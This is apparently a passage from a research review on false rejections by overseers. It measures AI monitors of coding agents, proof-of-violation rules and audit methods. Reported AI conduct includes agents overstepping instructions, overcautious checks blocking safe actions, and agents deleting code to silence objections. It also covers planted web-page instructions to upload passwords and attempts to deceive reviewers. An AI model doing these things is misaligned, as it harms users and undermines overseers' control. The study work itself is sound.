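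In all these experiments the patient came to harm, so they show how people judge a physician after a bad outcome, not how often physicians get sued. They also don't measure whether physicians change their decisions as a result. In Brown University's account, jurors favoured the radiologist more when they were told how often the AI makes mistakes. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, for example, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. If lawyers routinely presented AI error rates in court, physicians might feel less pressure to agree with an AI.

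Pressure from an employer can work in the opposite direction. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who chooses between their own answer and an AI's, and loses standing if others see them relying on the AI. Without this penalty, the worker should switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and avoiding the penalty is worth 15 percentage points of accuracy to the worker, a worker who is 80% sure of their own answer will keep it, although switching would make them right more often. The worker doesn't underrate the AI or overrate their own judgment, so neither evidence of the AI's accuracy nor training in self-assessment would prevent these false rejections.

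## Review procedures that protect correct outputs

Besides setting a threshold for how much doubt justifies a rejection, an organisation has to decide who may reject an output, on what grounds, and what happens to the work afterwards. These rules affect how much harm false rejections do, even when the overseer's judgment stays the same. A mistaken comment on a code change, for instance, does less harm than a mistaken block. One rule discussed earlier leaves cases to the AI when it is confident, and another shows people the AI's evidence without its verdict. Other rules limit people's power to overrule the AI.

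### Requiring proof of a violation

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a rule that lets an AI overseer replace a proposal only after proving that the proposal breaks a requirement. In the first task, the overseer sees seven possible policies and how far each one is from what seven invented people want. A policy is acceptable if it is within a set distance of what one protected person wants, and the best acceptable policy is the one with the smallest total distance for all seven people. The overseer also sees a proposal, which is either the best policy, another acceptable policy, or one that breaks the limit. It then recommends either the proposed policy or a different one.

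Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations from the overseer. When the overseer can overrule freely, every recommendation takes effect. When proof is required, a recommendation takes effect only if the overseer gives figures showing that the proposal breaks the limit and the replacement doesn't, and an ordinary program checks those figures. The second task works the same way, but the options are sets of public projects that have to fit a budget and reach enough of a protected group.

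Two open models acted as overseers, and each saw 96 proposals of each kind in each task.

| Task and overseer | Correct proposals spoiled, free power | Correct proposals spoiled, proof required | Acceptable proposals replaced with the best option, free power | The same, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen3-8B | 85 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | 85 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Projects, Qwen3-8B | 57 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
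| Projects, Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 0 | 84 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the rule itself, because nobody can prove that a proposal breaks a limit when it doesn't, but the other figures had to be measured. In the policy task, the proof requirement prevented 85 false rejections and blocked a few improvements. In the project task, it prevented 39 false rejections but blocked 84 real improvements by Mistral. It hardly affected the repair of proposals that did break a limit, blocking only two of Qwen's repairs in the project task.

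Whether the requirement helps therefore depends on how many proposals are already correct. For Qwen in the project task, it raises the chance of the best outcome by 59.4 percentage points when the proposal is correct and lowers it by 51.0 points when the proposal is merely acceptable. If proposals that break a limit are excluded, the requirement raises the overall chance of the best outcome when more than 46% of the remaining proposals are correct (51.0/(59.4 + 51.0)). For Mistral, the threshold is 68%. In the policy task, the thresholds are only 2% for Qwen and 7% for Mistral.

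The overseers spoiled far fewer correct proposals in a simpler version of the policy task, where only one option met the limit. When they didn't have to give proof, Qwen spoiled 8 of 96 and Mistral spoiled 5. They seem to have been fairly good at checking whether an option met the limit but bad at finding the smallest total, so the proof requirement restricted them to the part they could do.

Both models are small, and Ali ran them compressed on a single Apple computer. Stronger models would presumably spoil fewer proposals. The tasks were synthetic, with seven options and a known best answer. A program can check a budget or a minimum, but not whether a report is well argued. If the requirement leaves out something important, the rule will also protect proposals that are wrong in that respect.

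In software, a reviewer can prove that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it returns the wrong answer. In Farrag's study, a coding agent often rejected a program after running only its own replacement. Requiring proof would have made the agent first show that the original failed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a looser restriction, under which its AI code reviewer can block a change only for serious problems. This keeps mistaken minor objections from blocking a change, but the reviewer still decides which problems are serious.

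### Adding "retain" and "escalate"

The overseers in the first experiment always had to name a policy, which may have encouraged them to make changes. Ali therefore repeated the policy task with 48 proposals of each kind, explicitly allowing the overseer to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate the case if it couldn't verify the comparison.

Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals. It also retained all 48 acceptable ones instead of improving them, and it retained 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the limit. It also repaired 47 of the 48 proposals that broke the limit and found the best policy for 30 of the 48 acceptable ones. Neither model ever escalated.

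In signal detection terms, the new options seem to have greatly raised Qwen's threshold for rejecting, but left Mistral's unchanged. An organisation that added a "retain" button and tested it only on Qwen would wrongly conclude that the button prevents false rejections. Combining the three options with the proof requirement saved all 48 correct proposals that Mistral had spoiled, but lost the 30 improvements Mistral had made.

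### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little damage. When an agent needs to act outside it, such as by contacting a website, it traditionally stops and asks the user. This gives the user the final say on every risky action, but most requests are harmless.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at OpenAI reacted to approval prompts from Codex, the company's coding agent. Some turned the restrictions off altogether. A sizable minority allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything. Others approved commands without understanding them. An unnecessary interruption is a mild false rejection because it delays a safe action, and enough of them led people to remove the safeguard.

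Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how closely people read approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, and changed the text of one prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands they refused.

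### A second model in place of the user

In OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, a second AI agent reviews each request to leave the sandbox, considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved all but seven of the other 720. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, whereas the old procedure would have interrupted people all 720 times.

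Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on dangerous actions, many of them synthetic. It denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for instance by sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by a planted instruction, such as text on a web page telling the agent to upload a password. In a third test, where denying any one action in a harmful run counted as success, it succeeded in 96.1% of runs. They caution that people and AI systems trying to deceive Auto-review sometimes succeeded, and that it can't monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

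### What an approval rate leaves out

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. That rate would be the same whether the seven denied actions in the snapshot were all safe or all dangerous, so it doesn't show how many denials were mistaken. If nearly all requests are safe, though, the approval rate does limit the false rejection rate to about 1%. A reviewer that rejected 40% of its cases could have a much higher false rejection rate.

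For a better comparison than the raw rate, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved and found that Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the false rejection rate was 0.9%. But people who approve commands without reading them will approve some dangerous ones, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

The share of sessions with a denial doesn't show whether an automated check blocks the right actions, because wrong denials count too. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial by its automated check, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial even if every action was safe (1 − 0.996²⁶).

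### A second look at rejections

The 0.4% in that calculation comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which tested the check on 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Claude Code. The check has two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when unsure. If the first verdict is to block, the same model examines the action again with careful reasoning, and the second verdict determines whether the action is blocked.

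| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreaching actions allowed | Synthetic data thefts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage reviews only rejections, it can reverse false rejections but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It can also wrongly release actions that the first stage was right to block. The second stage adds little work, since most actions never need it.

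Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the rates for real overreaching actions, the second look prevents about 8,100 false rejections per 100,000 actions and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. It is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false rejection. Most actions are below that threshold, but deleting a database that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild may not be. An organisation could keep the second look for ordinary actions but not for a few very harmful ones. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the check is designed never to approve.

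The estimate is rough because the test set contained only 52 real overreaching actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

### What happens after a rejection

A false rejection does less harm if the work can continue. If every denial ended the session, a false rejection rate of 0.4% would end 87% of sessions with 500 reviewed actions, assuming independent errors. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the agent the reason for a denial and tell it to find a safer method rather than a way around the block. At OpenAI, Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Anthropic says a false rejection usually means a single retry.

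Both companies also limit retries. Claude Code prompts the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, gives limits of three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The limits are meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but they also catch repeated false rejections. Three independent errors in a row would be extremely rare at an error rate of 0.4%, but if the check has no information that a company's own server is trustworthy, it may block every upload to it.

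Giving reasons for a rejection can help an agent repair real faults. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents that were told which rule was broken and where repaired most violations, but some just deleted the part of the program that had caused the objection. The success rate was 71–86% when deletions counted as failures, and would have been 86–100% if the only test were whether the fault was gone. An agent could respond to a mistaken objection in the same way and delete working code. The four Codex runs that continued by a "safer" route may also have produced something slower or less complete, so counting recovered runs can understate the harm done by a false rejection.

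Someone also needs the power to reverse a mistaken rejection. With Auto-review, a user can approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse if the policy forbids that kind of action to everyone. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that teaches coding agents from users' corrections, similarly limits a successful appeal to the unchanged output and leaves the rule in place. Narrow appeals stop one exception from weakening the whole policy, but the same false rejection can recur.

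Changing the rule behind a wrong output prevents the mistake from recurring but risks creating new errors elsewhere. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a compromise for systems that learn from expert corrections. The expert states the right output and the rule behind it, and the correction takes effect only if the system's operator approves it. Each correction takes two people's time, so the method suits mistakes that keep recurring.

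### Letting people adjust a forecast

In the cases so far, overseers could only accept or reject an output. People may be less likely to reject an algorithm outright if they can change its answer a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to forecast school students' results on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, but they read that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose in advance whether to use the model or rely on their own forecasts.

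In the first study, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32% chose the model when they couldn't alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't alter it. With a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, as did 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People wanted some control over the forecasts, but they seemed not to mind when the limit was tight.

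Accuracy also improved in both studies, because people who refused the model made much larger errors. The adjustments themselves did not help. In the third study, all 818 participants first worked with the model and then chose a method for a second round:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
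| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap. But participants randomly offered limited adjustments also did better than those offered unlimited ones. Allowing only small adjustments therefore makes people more willing to accept the forecasts without letting them do much harm. However, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out, it would also stop someone with important private information from making a large correction that the forecast needed.

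The effect may have little to do with algorithms. In another of their experiments, allowing small adjustments raised the share of people who chose a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and raised the share who chose another person's by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing to imperfect advice they can't change, whether it comes from a model or a person.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found further evidence of the effect on use. They had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. More people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

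The effect on accuracy depends on what people would otherwise do. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same student forecasts with 292 people in Switzerland, but had them choose between advice from a model and equally accurate advice from a person. People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the advice, and seven percentage points more often when they could. Letting them adjust the advice also made the final forecasts less accurate. Because both sources were equally accurate, choosing the model more often did nothing to offset the bad adjustments. People were also less likely to adjust the advice that contained the largest errors.

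These experiments used numerical forecasts. A yes-or-no verdict cannot be adjusted slightly, so the closest equivalent is the version in which people could overrule half of the forecasts. Such a limit would have to prevent the mistaken overrulings, but the bail study found that people who overruled well and people who overruled badly did so about equally often.

### Inserting known-correct outputs

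To know whether any of these procedures works, an organisation has to measure false rejections while the system is running. The most direct way is to mix in outputs it already knows are correct and count how many the overseer rejects. These could be code changes that have run without trouble for a year, or diagnoses that later tests confirmed. In Anthropic's test with the dangerous command, the tester's answer had no effect on the real work, so planting a safe but unusual command in the same way would measure false rejections safely.

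The organisation can test an AI overseer by running recorded work through it separately, as Anthropic did with its 10,000 actions. METR's study of software maintainers applied the same idea to people, with already accepted human-written changes as the control.

The main drawback of this test is the time it takes. If human overseers see 200 inserted outputs and spend five minutes on each, the test takes about 17 hours, plus the work of confirming that the outputs are correct. If they reject ten, the estimated false rejection rate is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Detecting a rate as low as 0.4% requires thousands of items, which is practical only with an AI overseer.

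The choice of test items matters as much as their number. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Claude Code's check blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%). The rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic was 0.4%. The stress test varied how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was, so it probably contained far more borderline cases. A useful test would include ordinary work in its usual proportions and measure a separate rejection rate for correct outputs that look suspicious.

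AI overseers need this test again after every change. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, new instructions for Codex's reviewer in July 2026 made it treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. Running a few hundred routine uploads through the new version before release would have taken only some computing time and would probably have revealed the problem.

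### Auditing rejections

Inserted items may differ from real ones, so re-checking a sample of actual rejections is also useful. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 outputs and rejects 400. Specialists re-examine 100 of the rejected outputs and find 60 correct, which suggests about 240 false rejections. To calculate the false rejection rate, the organisation also needs to check a sample of the accepted outputs. If 1% of accepted outputs are flawed, the overseer accepted 9,504 correct outputs and wrongly rejected about 240, so the false rejection rate is about 2.5% (240/9,744).

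At half an hour each, re-checking 100 rejections takes 50 hours, and checking the sample of accepted outputs adds to that. The specialists should see both kinds mixed together, without the original verdicts, which might sway them. Ordinary records can provide a signal with less work, but it is less reliable because users contest only the denials they notice and care about. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often users override Auto-review and which commands it often flags, and OpenAI keeps transcripts that users can analyse later.

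Sometimes a specialist can't tell whether a rejected action would have turned out well. To find out, an organisation could let a random sample of rejected actions go ahead, but only where it can undo any damage. Testing the actions in a simulation avoids this risk. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI overseer watches an agent do office work in a simulated system and may replace one irreversible action. Replaying the run without the intervention shows whether the agent would have succeeded. This requires a realistic copy of the system and probably several extra runs of each task, because agents don't behave the same way every time.

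### Recording reasons and varying the wording

An audit can show how many correct outputs were rejected but not why. Overseers can help explain the rejections by recording whether they found a specific fault, couldn't confirm something, or applied a policy. Each record may take a person only half a minute, but asking for reasons can change the decisions. People who must explain only their rejections have a small incentive to accept. In Jin and Chen's study, however, AI code reviewers rejected more correct programs when a rejection required an explanation and a fix. Asking for a reason before every decision, whether to accept or reject, may avoid both problems.

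Records of recruiters' disagreements with the AI can also do harm if nobody checks them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions to help employers comply with the EU's AI Act, asks whether human evaluations that differ from the AI's outputs are used to update the system. If they are, recruiters' false rejections will teach the AI to reject good applicants. The employer should therefore audit a sample of the disagreements before using them for updates.

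An organisation can test whether presentation causes its overseers to reject correct outputs by running a wording test like the one described earlier. It would randomly give each overseer one of two versions of the same output, and include flawed outputs as well as correct ones.

Of the four measurements, this one takes human overseers the most time. If they reject 10% of correct outputs under one wording and 15% under the other, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 680 judgments of correct outputs for each wording. At five minutes per judgment, that is 113 hours for both wordings, not counting judgments of flawed outputs. An AI overseer can judge both versions of every output in separate sessions, which requires fewer outputs and little else beyond computing time and a check that the two versions mean the same thing.
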